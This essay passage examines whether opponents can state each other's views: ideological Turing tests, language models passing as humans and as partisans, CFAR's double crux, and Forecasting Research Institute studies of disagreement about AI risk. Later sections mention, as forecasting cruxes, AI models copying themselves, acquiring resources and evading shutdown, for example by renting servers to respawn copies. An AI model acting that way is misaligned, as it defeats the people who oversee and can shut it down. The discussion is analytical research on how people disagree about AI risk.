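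Students who had defended the opposite view moved toward it, or at least toward the middle. The shift was 0.91 standard deviations for those who wrote and 0.51 for those who debated, and some of it remained in a second survey two to six weeks later. Those who wrote also felt warmer toward people who disagreed with them, by 0.45 standard deviations, but this had faded by the second survey, while those who debated kept a gain of 0.37. Gamba and colleagues ran all the debates before the writing sessions and had only 52 writers, so we can't safely conclude that debating has the more lasting effect.

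Arguing the other side's case was associated with a change of mind, but students whom the judges found sincere, or whose arguments they preferred, didn't change detectably more than the others. Only about 75 students debated for the side they opposed, so the study could have missed a small difference. If an optimist passes as a pessimist and is still an optimist the next day, these results give no reason to doubt the pass.

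### When a language model passes

Language models can now pass as people. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* reports on 1,023 games in which a judge exchanged messages with a person and a machine for five minutes and then said which was the person. Judges chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time when its instructions told it to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The figure fell to 36% when the instructions only told it to convince the judge it was human. The character gave the model a manner that judges liked, but can hardly have doubled what it knew about being human.

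The judges didn't test the other party very hard. They made small talk in 61% of the games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They explained their choices by citing style and the flow of the conversation more often than the other party's knowledge. They were most accurate when they said something strange to see what would happen, or tried known tricks for getting a chatbot to drop its instructions, but few did either. The success of strange remarks is a little encouraging for anyone who hopes to catch a human impostor with an unexpected question.

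Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, comes closer to testing whether a model can pass as a partisan rather than just as a person. He gave four small models eight political characters, ranging from far left to far right, and had them reply to 180 discussions from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The models generally stayed in character. They stuck to their assigned ideology more closely, and produced more extreme material, when answering a counterargument than when answering the opening post. One of the four models did all the scoring, so we don't know whether real partisans would have thought the replies came from their own side.

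Pressing a model with objections may therefore make it exaggerate its role instead of abandoning it. Real believers sometimes concede a point to a good objection, as the pessimist did about the thousand copies. Olejnik suggests that too much consistency could reveal that an account is automated, and judges might reasonably also be suspicious of a human who never concedes anything.

A model that passes the test may understand the view it imitates, or it may not, in which case the test is too easy. Either way, it has learned to sound right by absorbing a great deal of text, and an optimist who has spent years reading pessimists' posts may have done the same on a smaller scale. But he can't remember nearly as much as a model can, so if he gives a convincing answer to a question he hasn't seen before, he probably had to work it out from the view itself. That makes his answer better evidence of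 understanding than the model's.

We can infer much less from a short written statement. The researchers in Experimental History's study collected the statements before ChatGPT existed, so the writers had no chatbot to help them. In a written test today, some participants might have a model write their statements.

### Is it enough to sound right?

A skeptic could go further and say that a convincing performance never proves anything about understanding. Suppose a pessimist friend dictates all the optimist's answers through an earpiece. The optimist will pass however long the test is and however clever the questions are, but he may not understand anything he says. The judges see only the answers, which are the same whether he understands them or not. An optimist with a good memory could also give some of those answers without an earpiece and without understanding them.

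One reply is that this hardly matters in a debate. If the optimist states the pessimists' view correctly and answers objections as they would, the audience hears the case that pessimists actually make. Brand and colleagues take a similar position. They accept that a test of mimicry can't reveal what the mimic believes, but they think people must be able to represent each other's beliefs accurately to disagree productively, even if that isn't sufficient.

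I think this reply works for the debate itself. But when the optimist goes home and writes an essay against pessimism without the earpiece, he has to judge for himself which objections the pessimists could easily answer, and he may spend ten pages on the thousand copies.

Whether he understands the argument also matters for explaining why the two sides disagree. If he passes by reciting and still thinks the case for expecting an AI takeover is silly, we might wrongly conclude that he understands the pessimists and just cares about different things. He may never have noticed how much their argument depends on the factual claim that systems trained in the same way will fail in the same way. Had he noticed, he might have accepted that claim, or at least wanted to see it tested.

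## What is a double crux, and does looking for one settle disagreements?

An optimist can know the pessimists' case thoroughly and still overlook a factual claim it depends on. Double crux is a procedure for finding such claims. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning, developed it and was teaching it by October 2015. Duncan Sabien, who worked there, described it in an essay for CFAR's website and later in a chapter of CFAR's handbook.

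In his main example, one parent supports school uniforms because she thinks they make it harder for rich and poor students to judge one another by their clothes. Another parent opposes uniforms and thinks they have no such effect. Her claim about clothes is a crux for her if she would stop supporting uniforms on learning that it was false. It is also a crux for him, and therefore a double crux, if he would start supporting uniforms on learning that it was true.

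Sabien calls the belief in dispute A and the crux B. The two people must disagree about B. The one who believes A must be ready to give it up if B turns out to be false, and the one who rejects A must be ready to accept it if B turns out to be true. Both then accept "if B, then A" and "if not B, then not A".

### How to look for one

Sabien thinks people need four things to use the procedure. They have to be able to think that they might be wrong. They have to assume good faith, meaning that the other person came to their beliefs for reasons and that anyone with the same experiences would believe roughly the same. They have to accept that a well-defined question, such as how many grasshoppers are alive at this moment, has a true answer even if nobody could ever find it. And they have to be curious, if not about the subject then at least about how the other person sees it.

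Double crux works best when both people know the procedure and have agreed to use it. One person can also try it with an opponent who has never heard of it, but Sabien warns that an angry opponent may see a request for their underlying reasons as a trap. He advises saying what would change your own mind, and admitting where you are unsure, before asking the opponent to do the same.

The procedure has five steps. The two people start by finding a disagreement, which can be a difference in confidence, such as 60% against 90%. Then they make it specific by defining their terms and looking for a test case. For example, instead of arguing over whether Steve should be more sociable, they ask whether he should have said hello when he got off the elevator yesterday. Vague words can create a disagreement or hide one. Sabien's handbook chapter, *Double Crux*, retells a story about Sherman Kent, who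 worked at the CIA in the 1950s. Kent's analysts had all agreed to write "serious possibility" in a report, but he discovered that the odds they had in mind ranged from 20% to 80%.

In the third step, the search, each person lists their own cruxes, preferably before hearing the other's, and then they compare lists. People often find it hard to list their cruxes, because a familiar opinion can feel as if it has no reasons behind it. Sabien suggests that they describe the future they expect if they get their way. A parent who can't say why she wants uniforms may be able to describe the better school she imagines and notice which parts of it matter to her.

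In the fourth step, they imagine finding out that B is true, and then that it is false, and check whether they would really change their minds about A. A supporter of uniforms might discover that she would still want them even if they did nothing for poorer students, which means she has another reason she hasn't mentioned. The last step is to repeat the process, because B may be as hard to check as A was. They may need to look for a crux of B, and then a crux of that, until they reach something they can look up or test.

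In an ordinary argument, people have a motive to hide what would change their minds. Someone who wants to win might list her real reason among ten others, so that her opponent wastes his time on those. In a double crux, she would stop him as soon as he started on a point that couldn't change her mind. She knows much better than he does how her beliefs depend on one another, so telling him saves them both effort.

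### A worked example

In this fictional example, Paula is a pessimist about AI and Oliver is an optimist. A is the claim that AI will cause a catastrophe. They settle on B, the claim that AI trained by present methods will pursue goals its developers did not intend. A chatbot that flatters its users might already fit that description, so they agree to count only goals that survive the developers' best efforts to remove them. They then write down their estimates.

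| | Chance of B | Chance of A if B is true | Chance of A if B is false | Chance of A overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paula | 80% | 50% | 5% | 41% |
| Oliver | 5% | 40% | 1% | 3% |

The last column is calculated from the others using P(A) = P(B) × P(A | B) + P(not B) × P(A | not B), where P(A | B) is the probability of A if B is true. For Paula this is 0.80 × 0.50 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.41. For Oliver it is 0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0295, or about 3%.

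They start 38 points apart. If they learned that B is true, Paula would move to 50% and Oliver to 40%, and the gap would shrink to 10 points. If they learned that B is false, Paula would move to 5% and Oliver to 1%, a gap of 4 points. Most of their disagreement about catastrophe comes from their disagreement about B. If Oliver adopted Paula's 80% for B and kept his other estimates, his estimate of catastrophe would rise to 32%.

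B doesn't meet Sabien's strict conditions, though. Even Paula thinks a catastrophe is less likely than not, and Oliver would still think so if he learned that B was true. But people who argue about AI usually want to know what to do, which depends more on whether the risk is above their threshold for acting than on whether it is above 50%. Suppose both of them would halt the development of more powerful systems if the chance of catastrophe were above 10%. Paula now wants a halt and Oliver doesn't. Oliver would want one too if he learned that B was true, and Paula would no longer want one if she learned that it was false, so B is a double crux for the decision. With a threshold of 45%, B would not be a double crux, because learning that it was true would leave Paula above the threshold and Oliver below it.

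Finding B has not changed their estimates, which are still 41% and 3%. Sabien counts it as success anyway. In the handbook he says that two people have won once they agree on the same if-then statements, because they then share a picture of what causes what. Before, Paula and Oliver could only have agreed to disagree. Now they both know that unintended goals would be very dangerous, that AI would be much safer without such goals, and which research could bring them together. They can also stop arguing about everything else. This is a gain, but a modest one if nobody can find out whether B is true.

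Settling B may take a lot of evidence. Suppose a laboratory test gives a result that Paula and Oliver agree is three times as likely if B is true as if it is false. Paula's probability for B rises from 80% to 92%, and Oliver's from 5% to 14%. Their estimates for catastrophe become 47% and 6%, slightly further apart than before. A result a hundred times as likely if B is true would bring their estimates much closer, to 50% and 34%.

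Paula and Oliver should say beforehand how they would interpret each possible result, as in any research meant to narrow a disagreement. If they designed the test together, it would be an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents jointly choose the questions or experiments meant to decide between their views. Double crux could help them choose a question worth testing.

### A disagreement that isn't a crux

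Petra, another pessimist, also gives B 80%, and Omar, another optimist, also gives it 5%. They disagree about B as much as Paula and Oliver do, so they might easily spend an evening debating it.

| | Chance of B | Chance of A if B is true | Chance of A if B is false | Chance of A overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petra | 80% | 50% | 40% | 48% |
| Omar | 5% | 4% | 1% | 1% |

The evening would be mostly wasted. Petra and Omar are about 47 points apart now, and they would be 46 points apart if they learned that B is true and 39 if they learned that it is false. Petra thinks perfectly obedient AI would be nearly as dangerous, because somebody would order it to do something terrible. Omar thinks developers would switch off a system with unintended goals long before it could do much harm. Petra and Omar would do better to talk about who will control obedient AI, or how quickly developers would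 notice a fault.

A belief can also be a crux for only one of two people. Paula and Omar, for example, start about 40 points apart. If they learned that B is false, she would drop to 5%, close to his 1%. But if they learned that B is true, she would rise to 50% and he would rise only to 4%, widening the gap to 46 points. Paula might be baffled that Omar concedes B, the point she cares about most, and hardly changes his mind.

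### Is B just another way of saying A?

One of Sabien's readers pointed out that if B implies A, and not-B implies not-A, then A and B are logically equivalent. He asked how an equivalent claim could explain anything.

He is right about the logic, but two claims can be true in the same cases without meaning the same thing. If you dip litmus paper in a liquid, "the paper turns red" and "the liquid is acidic" are true together, but you can see only the color, so someone who wants to know about the acid has good reason to look at the paper. The equivalence also depends on background beliefs, such as that the paper isn't faulty. Similarly, the fact that uniforms hide differences in wealth is a reason to adopt them only for someone who already cares about those differences and doesn't think uniforms cost too much.

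The search for a double crux can fail in the way the objection describes. If Paula proposed "AI will do something terrible to humanity" as B, Oliver would agree that it was crucial, and they would have learned nothing. Sabien prefers a B that is more concrete than A and easier to check. In practice, people also rarely accept both implications without exception. Paula gives catastrophe a 50% chance if B is true, so for her A and B are far from equivalent.

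### What if there are many weak reasons?

In *Contra double crux*, Gregory Lewis (2017) makes the most serious objection, which is that reasonable people don't have cruxes on most difficult topics. His own views on whether God exists, or whether Britain should raise its top rate of tax, rest on many considerations, and he could lose any one of them without changing his mind. It would be rarer still for two people to share a crux. One reader roughly estimated that if each person independently has a crux a third of the time, both will have one in about a tenth of disagreements, and they will have the same one in perhaps a twentieth of disagreements.

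A pessimist could easily be in Lewis's position. Suppose she starts at a 10% chance of catastrophe and has six independent reasons for worry, each of which doubles the odds. Together they raise her estimate to 88%. If you refute one completely, her estimate falls to 78%. You would have to refute three before she thought a catastrophe less likely than not. None of the six is a crux, and if you ask her to name a crux, she may pick whichever reason is easiest to state.

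CFAR's advice partly allows for this. If each person has about eight reasons, any five of which would be enough, Sabien tells them to say so and carry on however seems sensible. But then they are no longer looking for a double crux. Lewis complains that "crux", used this loosely, just means "important consideration", which everyone already understands.

Eli Tyre, who taught double crux at CFAR, had a better answer. He has many reasons to believe that objects near him accelerate at about 9.8 meters per second squared as they fall, including textbooks and experiments he did at school. If he learned he was on the moon, all of them would become irrelevant. The pessimist's six reasons may likewise share an assumption, for example that AI will act on long-term plans rather than just answer questions. If so, they aren't independent, and the assumption could be a crux even though she didn't list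 it. People often leave out such assumptions because they take them for granted.

Sabien replied that most people's beliefs are less balanced than Lewis's. He thinks a belief usually rests mainly on one reason, and people collect the others later because a long list looks impressive. Lewis thinks this would make double crux harmful, because someone whose view of a hard question depends on a single point is probably giving that point too much weight. If two people both make this error, they may converge on the same point and become more confident in a mistake. Paula and Oliver could guard against this by asking whether people who know the subject well also treat B as decisive.

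Lewis suggested investigating how often people have cruxes by asking careful thinkers how confident they are in a belief and in each of the main considerations behind it. A belief that needs every one of those considerations can't be more probable than the least probable of them, but if they support it separately, it can be more probable than any of them. Lewis offered to bet, at odds that favored his opponent, that in more than a quarter of cases people would be more confident in the belief than in at least one of its main considerations.

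The test needs some care, because Oliver would break the rule too. He is 97% confident that there will be no catastrophe but only 95% confident that B is false, since he thinks we would probably survive even if B were true. Yet B accounts for most of his disagreement with Paula. Breaking the rule therefore shows that someone's belief doesn't strictly depend on the supposed crux, but the crux may still be the most useful thing to discuss.

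Lewis prefers a method he has seen good philosophers use. Each person offers the considerations that weigh most with them. They rank these considerations by how much each could shift their confidence and how likely either person is to change their mind about it. They then discuss the most promising one until they would learn more from the next. No consideration has to be decisive, and the two people don't have to share any. An atheist and a theist might spend an hour on the problem of evil without expecting it to settle whether God exists. Sabien thought this method overlapped with double crux by about 85%, while Lewis put the overlap at 25%, so they evidently disagreed about what double crux is.

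Lewis's method seems the safer place to start for disagreements about AI, because the arguments are so varied. It would help Petra and Omar, who have no shared crux on B, and it would add very little work for Paula and Oliver, because B would top both their lists.

### What if they disagree about what counts as evidence?

Another reader asked what happens when two people decide what is true in entirely different ways, for instance when one trusts experiments and the other trusts faith. If they keep asking each other for deeper reasons, they will eventually reach that difference, and it isn't clear what they should do next. Sabien's preconditions don't help much here, because they require both people to believe that a question has a true answer, but not to agree on what would reveal it.

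People who argue about AI can have a milder form of this problem. One may accept only evidence from existing systems, while another will rely on theoretical arguments about more powerful ones. They could make this difference their B and ask whether such theoretical arguments have usually been right about other technologies. That question has an answer in principle, but they would have to agree on which past arguments were similar enough to count, and each may favor the cases that support their own view. Someone who replied to the reader suggested asking what experiences led each person to their standards. This might help, though nobody in the exchange claimed to have a reliable method.

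Sometimes the two people don't know enough about the topic. A reader of the handbook chapter describes a discussion with several double crux practitioners that was much like people with no medical training judging whether a surgeon is operating correctly. They searched their own beliefs for a testable B when they should have read a textbook. Lewis similarly guesses that reading about a topic is surprisingly often a better way to form accurate beliefs than discussing it.

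### Can a "should" have a crux?

Sabien's example was that students should wear uniforms. A reader objected that this fails Sabien's own precondition because it has no objectively true answer, since its truth depends mainly on what "should" means. Sabien answered that people will always talk this way, and that when someone says "we should do X", you can think of a few things they might mean and ask which one it is. "Schools should have uniforms" might turn into "uniforms would reduce bullying by more than they would annoy the students", which is at least partly factual.

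Tyre thought double crux was best suited to quick disagreements between people with similar goals about what to do. A colleague of his gave examples such as two founders deciding whether to concentrate on improving their product, or two housemates deciding whether to have music at a party. If the founders both want the company to succeed, almost any disagreement they have about strategy depends on a prediction.

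When people want different things, the procedure can mislead them. One skeptic thought that most disagreements are either too easy for double crux, because you can look up the answer, or too hard, because they depend on values. He feared that people facing a hard one would choose a B that sounds relevant and measurable but has little to do with why they disagree. Two parents might agree to settle whether spanking is wrong by checking whether spanked children earn less as adults, when neither cares much about earnings. People arguing about AI could make the same mistake with a convenient test score. They should notice the mistake at Sabien's fourth step, but only if they are honest about whether the result would change their minds.

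Two people who search honestly may find no double crux to check and still disagree about policy. They learn something from this, but much less if they stopped because they were tired or couldn't think of any more cruxes.

### Does it work?

Most of the evidence comes from people who taught the technique. Tyre reported in 2017 that he had seen it completely resolve disagreements. In one case, two people who disagreed about opening a country's borders discovered that one of them expected open borders to bring hardly any more immigrants than the existing rules. They settled that question with published statistics and a rough calculation. But most of the successes Tyre could remember were between CFAR staff, who knew the technique very well. He said it was hard to use and that he was not convinced it was the best way to resolve disagreements. He thought most of its value came from habits people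 could use in any conversation, such as asking themselves what would change their mind.

At the end of CFAR's class on double crux, participants paired off, looked for something they disagreed about, and spent about 20 minutes on it, with staff available to help. Of 124 people who answered a short questionnaire afterwards, 49% said they had found a double crux. That is about ten times the reader's estimate of one in twenty, and within the 40% to 70% range at which Sabien had said he would value the technique highly.

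But these people chose their own disagreements, so they could pick ones that seemed likely to work. They had also just spent about an hour hearing that double cruxes exist, and they judged for themselves whether they had found one. Lewis would probably call some of their discoveries important considerations rather than double cruxes.

Participants rated the value of their conversation from 0 to 10. Those who found a double crux gave it an average of 8.08, and the others gave it 7.56. The difference was bigger between people who had easily found an interesting disagreement (8.14) and those who had struggled to find one (7.08). Even participants who didn't find a double crux generally liked the exercise, and some of what they liked may have been the chance to talk seriously with an interesting stranger. CFAR didn't ask whether anyone had changed their mind, or whether their beliefs had become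 more accurate.

Lewis argues that the good results come from the preconditions, because two people who are humble, curious and willing to assume good faith will have a productive conversation whether or not they look for a double crux. CFAR once made an informal comparison at a workshop. Tyre and a colleague taught double crux to half the participants, while Sabien talked with the other half about what makes such conversations go wrong or go well. Sabien reported that the half who had learned double crux did noticeably better when they later tried to resolve disagreements.

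That is weak evidence against Lewis. Sabien gave no figures and did not say how CFAR divided the group or who judged the results. He also pointed out that only the people who learned double crux had been told to turn their disagreement into specific observations or predictions. That instruction alone might explain the difference, and people can follow it without looking for a shared crux.

Lewis was also unimpressed by the rest of the evidence, because instructors want their technique to work and participants who have paid thousands of dollars for a workshop want to have learned something. He compared their reports to those of chiropractors and their satisfied patients, which most people at CFAR would dismiss. He offered to bet at 4 to 1 that if CFAR ever got a study through peer review, the study would show no significant benefit on an objective measure chosen in advance. Someone else in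 the discussion was willing to take a version of the bet if CFAR's own instructors did the teaching.

In the handbook chapter, which appears to date from July 2022, Sabien writes that the technique has had some preliminary success but "has yet to receive formal study", although CFAR had been teaching it for nearly seven years by then. Without a controlled study, nobody can say whether pairs who look for a double crux come to agree more often than equally well-meaning pairs who just talk, or whether they end up closer to the truth when they do.

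Outsiders who wanted to judge the technique for themselves had few examples. The best known is a public double crux between the blogger Sarah Constantin and John Salvatier, held at a CFAR alumni reunion, about one of her posts. Salvatier thought the post had undervalued the intellectual side of the rationalist community, a loose network of people interested in reasoning well. Constantin (2017), in *Gleanings from Double Crux on "The Craft is Not The Community"*, calls the technique much better than a debate because the two people work together to find exactly where they disagree. Lewis struggled to find a double crux in her account. Much of the conversation was about whether Salvatier's own research was making progress, and Lewis doubted that settling this would have changed either of their minds about the community. Constantin may well have learned where they disagreed, but the procedure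 is meant to achieve more than that.

*Musings on Double Crux (and "Productive Disagreement")* observes that the technique had hardly reached anyone outside circles close to CFAR, and that people seemed to learn it mostly by word of mouth. It suggests that double crux may be too confusing or subtle to teach without personal contact and many examples. If so, two strangers who disagree about AI and have only read Sabien's essay shouldn't expect to do as well as his colleagues did.

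## Do the two sides still disagree once they can state each other's arguments?

At CFAR's workshops, pairs spent about 20 minutes looking for a double crux. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has run two much longer projects with people who disagree about AI risk, one with four months of discussion and another that lasted eight weeks. In both, participants explained their reasoning to each other, and FRI checked whether their estimates changed.

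### The 2022 tournament

The first project was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. Some of its 169 participants were specialists in threats to humanity, and the rest were superforecasters, generalists who had made unusually accurate forecasts in past tournaments. They estimated the chances of different disasters and tried to persuade one another. FRI could not reward people for correctly predicting extinction, so it mostly paid for other things, such as writing persuasive arguments and guessing what the other participants would predict.

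The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the human population to below 5,000. The median AI expert gave AI a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance of causing extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views, although both had an incentive to share their best arguments.

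The two sides disagreed much less about the near future. They gave similar answers to three questions about how well AI would do on standard tests by 2030. Superforecasters expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, while the experts expected it in 2030. Superforecasters' median estimate of extinction rose only to 1% when FRI asked them to assume that human-level AI would exist by 2070, so doubt that it would arrive does not fully explain their low estimates.

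Scott Alexander, in *The Extinction Tournament* (2023), suggested that many participants had hardly encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and that a couple of months of discussion, shared with a dozen other questions, probably wasn't enough to absorb them. He quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried than most. McCluskey didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. Many superforecasters thought recent progress was hype, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. His main success was with someone who found it mysterious how an AI could understand cause and effect. After McCluskey pointed him to work on the subject, this forecaster came to think the problem might be solvable, but he probably had other doubts that they never discussed.

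Another participant had the opposite complaint, that most people worried about AI knew machine learning only superficially and hadn't engaged with serious criticism of their views. If both complaints were fair, each side was rejecting arguments it didn't know well.

Alexander called the disagreement real and strong, and didn't think ignorance explained all of it. He lowered his estimate of the probability of AI-caused extinction from 33% to between 20% and 25% because so many capable people disagreed with him. But hearing their reasons made him less inclined to defer to them.

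### Eight weeks on one question

FRI designed its second project partly to answer critics like Alexander and McCluskey. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project as an adversarial collaboration. It ran in April and May 2023 with 22 participants and one main question, compared with 169 participants and 59 questions in the first project.

The skeptical group had nine superforecasters and two domain experts. All eleven had put the chance of AI-caused extinction below 1% in the tournament, and FRI chose them because they had explained their forecasts well and seemed easy to work with. The concerned group had eleven AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI. FRI expected them to put the risk above 10% and found them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study.

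The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined this as human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. A disaster that killed half of humanity would not count if the survivors rebuilt.

The skeptics started by reading a series of essays on AI risk by Holden Karnofsky, along with other material that Open Philanthropy's staff recommended. Both groups then argued on a private forum, where moderators stepped in when a discussion became combative. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. Most of the skeptics also attended three question sessions with experts on AI risk. FRI paid participants by the hour, for up to ten hours a week. The median skeptic worked 80 hours on the project, and the median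 concerned participant worked 31.

These were their estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe:

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptical group, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Skeptical group, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Skeptical group, range | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned group, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned group, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Concerned group, range | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |

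The concerned group's median estimate was 250 times the skeptics' median at the start and still about 170 times as high at the end. Five skeptics raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting one who was correcting a typo, so the skeptics showed no clear movement in either direction.

Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but the skeptics' arguments explain little of the change. GPT-4 had just come out, and politicians and the public were starting to pay attention to AI risk. Three of the six said they were less worried because of how policymakers were responding or seemed likely to respond. One of those three had mainly thought harder about what regulation might achieve, which the project may have prompted. A fourth had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived. A fifth moved some probability from existential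 catastrophe to an AI takeover that falls short of it, and the sixth gave no reason.

### Who judged whether they understood each other?

Rosenberg and colleagues think it unlikely that the groups disagreed mainly because they misunderstood each other. They base this partly on the video calls, in which each person had to summarize the other's views before the two looked for cruxes. The person being summarized could correct any mistakes.

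The researchers also rely on a survey at the end of the project, which asked everyone for each side's three best arguments. They sorted the answers and compared the arguments that skeptics and concerned participants gave for their own side with those the other group attributed to them. They concluded from the similarity that each group had a good model of what the other thought. They made this judgment themselves, without a score or a pass mark. The survey was a weaker check than the calls in that nobody had to approve the summary of their own view.

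The arguments for low risk compare like this:

| Skeptics' own arguments | Concerned participants' version |
|---|---|
| Many things would have to go wrong in a short time | Several things, many of them unprecedented, would have to go wrong |
| Killing everyone is hard | Killing everyone is hard, even if killing many people isn't |
| Theory shouldn't count for much without real examples | The arguments for risk are mostly theoretical |
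| People will probably learn to align and control AI | People have controlled other dangerous technologies |
| We have too little evidence that AI would want to harm large numbers of people | (no separate entry) |
| 2100 is too soon for AI to be that dangerous | (no separate entry) |

The last two rows concern how soon AI will far surpass people and how likely it is to develop dangerous goals, which Rosenberg and colleagues name among the main issues that divide the groups. The concerned participants may therefore have overlooked the points that mattered most. But each of them could list only three arguments, and some mentioned these points elsewhere. One, under the alias Quentin, thought the skeptics' most interesting point was how long it might take to integrate AI into the economy.

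The skeptics summarized the other side's view at least as accurately. They mentioned how fast AI had progressed, how hard alignment is, and why developers might be tempted to be careless. They also mentioned instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown.

But skeptics were much more likely than concerned participants to say that one of the best arguments for concern was that even an unlikely danger deserves great caution if it is bad enough. The median concerned participant put the danger at one in four when the project began, and so had less need for that argument. In an ideological Turing test, a skeptic who used it while posing as a concerned participant might have revealed that she was a skeptic. However, the survey asked for the *best* arguments, so a skeptic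 might reasonably have chosen one she found strong over one the concerned group relied on, which would be closer to steelmanning than to stating the group's view.

One skeptic, under the alias Blake, gave an answer that sounded somewhat like the concerned group: "Their smug dismissiveness notwithstanding, the risk-skeptic team has provided no convincing argument". Blake was complaining, on that group's behalf, that skeptics hadn't answered the case for instrumental convergence. FRI could have used such answers in a blind test by removing the names, mixing Blake's answers with those of five concerned participants, and asking worried AI researchers outside the study to identify the skeptic. A live conversation would have been a harder test than a few one-line arguments.

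FRI asked participants how satisfied they were with the other group in general, but didn't ask during the project whether that group understood them. Seven of the eleven skeptics were satisfied or very satisfied with the concerned group, and one was dissatisfied. Six of the eleven concerned participants were satisfied or very satisfied with the skeptics, and three were dissatisfied or very dissatisfied. Some participants commented that the other group misunderstood their arguments. Satisfaction can depend on things other than being understood, so the satisfaction figures are weak evidence of whether the groups understood each other.

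Rosenberg and colleagues describe their evidence against misunderstanding as moderate. They accept that there may be a deeper understanding than the ability to summarize an argument, and that it may take longer to reach. Still, the participants had spent weeks answering each other's objections, which is far more than the partisans who wrote 100 words about the opposing party had done. It would be surprising if most of them were still rejecting a caricature.

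### Looking for a shared crux

Perhaps the groups understood each other but expected different things to happen in the next few years. To find out, FRI asked them to look for cruxes. It used the word more narrowly than Sabien does, to mean a forecasting question, usually one with an answer by 2030. A good crux was one whose answer would change someone's estimate of the chance of catastrophe a lot on average, weighted by how likely each answer was. So an event that would greatly raise a skeptic's estimate is still a poor crux if she is almost certain it won't happen.

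FRI and the participants came up with about 250 ideas. FRI turned the most promising into 33 questions for quick forecasts of about ten minutes each, and four questions that participants spent about an hour on. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if the event happened. The researchers then worked out how likely a catastrophe would be if the event didn't happen. If A is the catastrophe and B is the event, the formula is

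P(A | not B) = [P(A) − P(B) × P(A | B)] / P(not B).

The best shared crux was whether METR, or an organization like it, would conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced AI models can devise effective strategies for copying themselves, acquire resources, and evade shutdown outside a controlled setting. For 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant, some version of this question would reduce their disagreement more than any other question.

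When the researchers ranked all 121 pairs by how much the question would help, Blake and the concerned participant Yael were in the middle.

| | Chance that METR finds these abilities | Chance of catastrophe now | If METR finds them | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake | 15% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |

Yael's last figure is (0.229 − 0.315 × 0.305) / 0.685 = 0.194. Yael and Blake are now 22.7 points apart. If METR finds these abilities, the gap will grow to about 30 points, because Yael will become more worried and Blake hardly will. If it doesn't, the gap will shrink to about 19 points.

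To calculate the expected gap, the researchers needed a single probability that METR would find the abilities, so they took the geometric mean of Blake's odds and Yael's, which gives about 22%. The expected gap is then 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.6 points, roughly one point less than now. Rosenberg and colleagues report a slightly larger reduction, of 5.35%, apparently because they measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale. On either calculation, around 95% of the disagreement would remain. Blake and Yael resemble Petra and Omar, who disagreed about unintended goals but would have stayed far apart even if they had learned the truth about those goals.

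Answering the question would bring the groups closer mainly by reassuring the concerned group. If METR found these abilities, the median skeptic's estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1%, but the median skeptic saw only a 1% chance of such a finding. The median concerned participant saw a 25% chance, and would become a little less worried if 2030 passed without one.

### Why was the best crux so weak?

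One reason is that someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect to become much more worried. If she thought there was a 20% chance that she would later raise her estimate to 1%, her current estimate would have to be at least 0.2%, twice what she says it is. She can consistently allow at most a 10% chance of that change. For the same reason, any event that would greatly alarm skeptics has to be one they think unlikely, so the study can't show that they are closed-minded.

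Another reason is that the questions had to have answers by 2030, while the catastrophe could come at any time until 2100, and the years after 2030 may matter more. Rosenberg and colleagues also acknowledge that there might be better cruxes that nobody in the study thought of.

People may also interpret the same answer differently. If they hear that a model has resisted shutdown, those who expect AI to be dangerous may imagine the model holding out against a powerful government, while others may imagine an experiment in which it only technically met the definition of resistance. A skeptic under the alias James made this point about METR's question. He thought the abilities might exist in a very weak form, and that finding them would probably lead people to improve their safeguards.

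Members of the concerned group disagreed about this too. Some would be more alarmed because dangerous AI would seem closer. Others would be somewhat reassured if evaluators had caught the abilities in time.

METR's question runs until December 31, 2030. A positive finding could answer it early, but a negative answer, the one that would narrow most of these gaps, can't come before the deadline, which in late 2026 is still four years away. METR's conclusion that AI models have roughly doubled the pace of work at Anthropic doesn't answer the question, because speeding up research is different from surviving outside a company's control. Even after a positive finding, people might still disagree about what counts as evading shutdown. A model that rents servers from several companies and starts a new copy whenever one is shut down has done something much easier than breaking into a secure data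 center.

### Different cruxes for each group

The questions that mattered most to one group usually mattered little to the other. Concerned participants cared about progress on alignment and about war between major powers. Skeptics cared about new technologies capable of killing everyone, and about AI that seeks power or intentionally sways an election on its own. Answering one group's most important questions would therefore often give the other group little reason to change its mind.

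Of the questions that would be answered by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For skeptics, it was whether the median superforecaster would come to put the risk of extinction at 5% or more. For concerned participants, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Nate Soares and Neel Nanda, would halve their estimates of the risk. If they did, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop from 25% to 6%. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered the question about the researchers would not change their estimates at all. One, under the alias Gus, said that these researchers seemed to think very differently from him, so if they couldn't convince him now, he wasn't sure he should follow them later.

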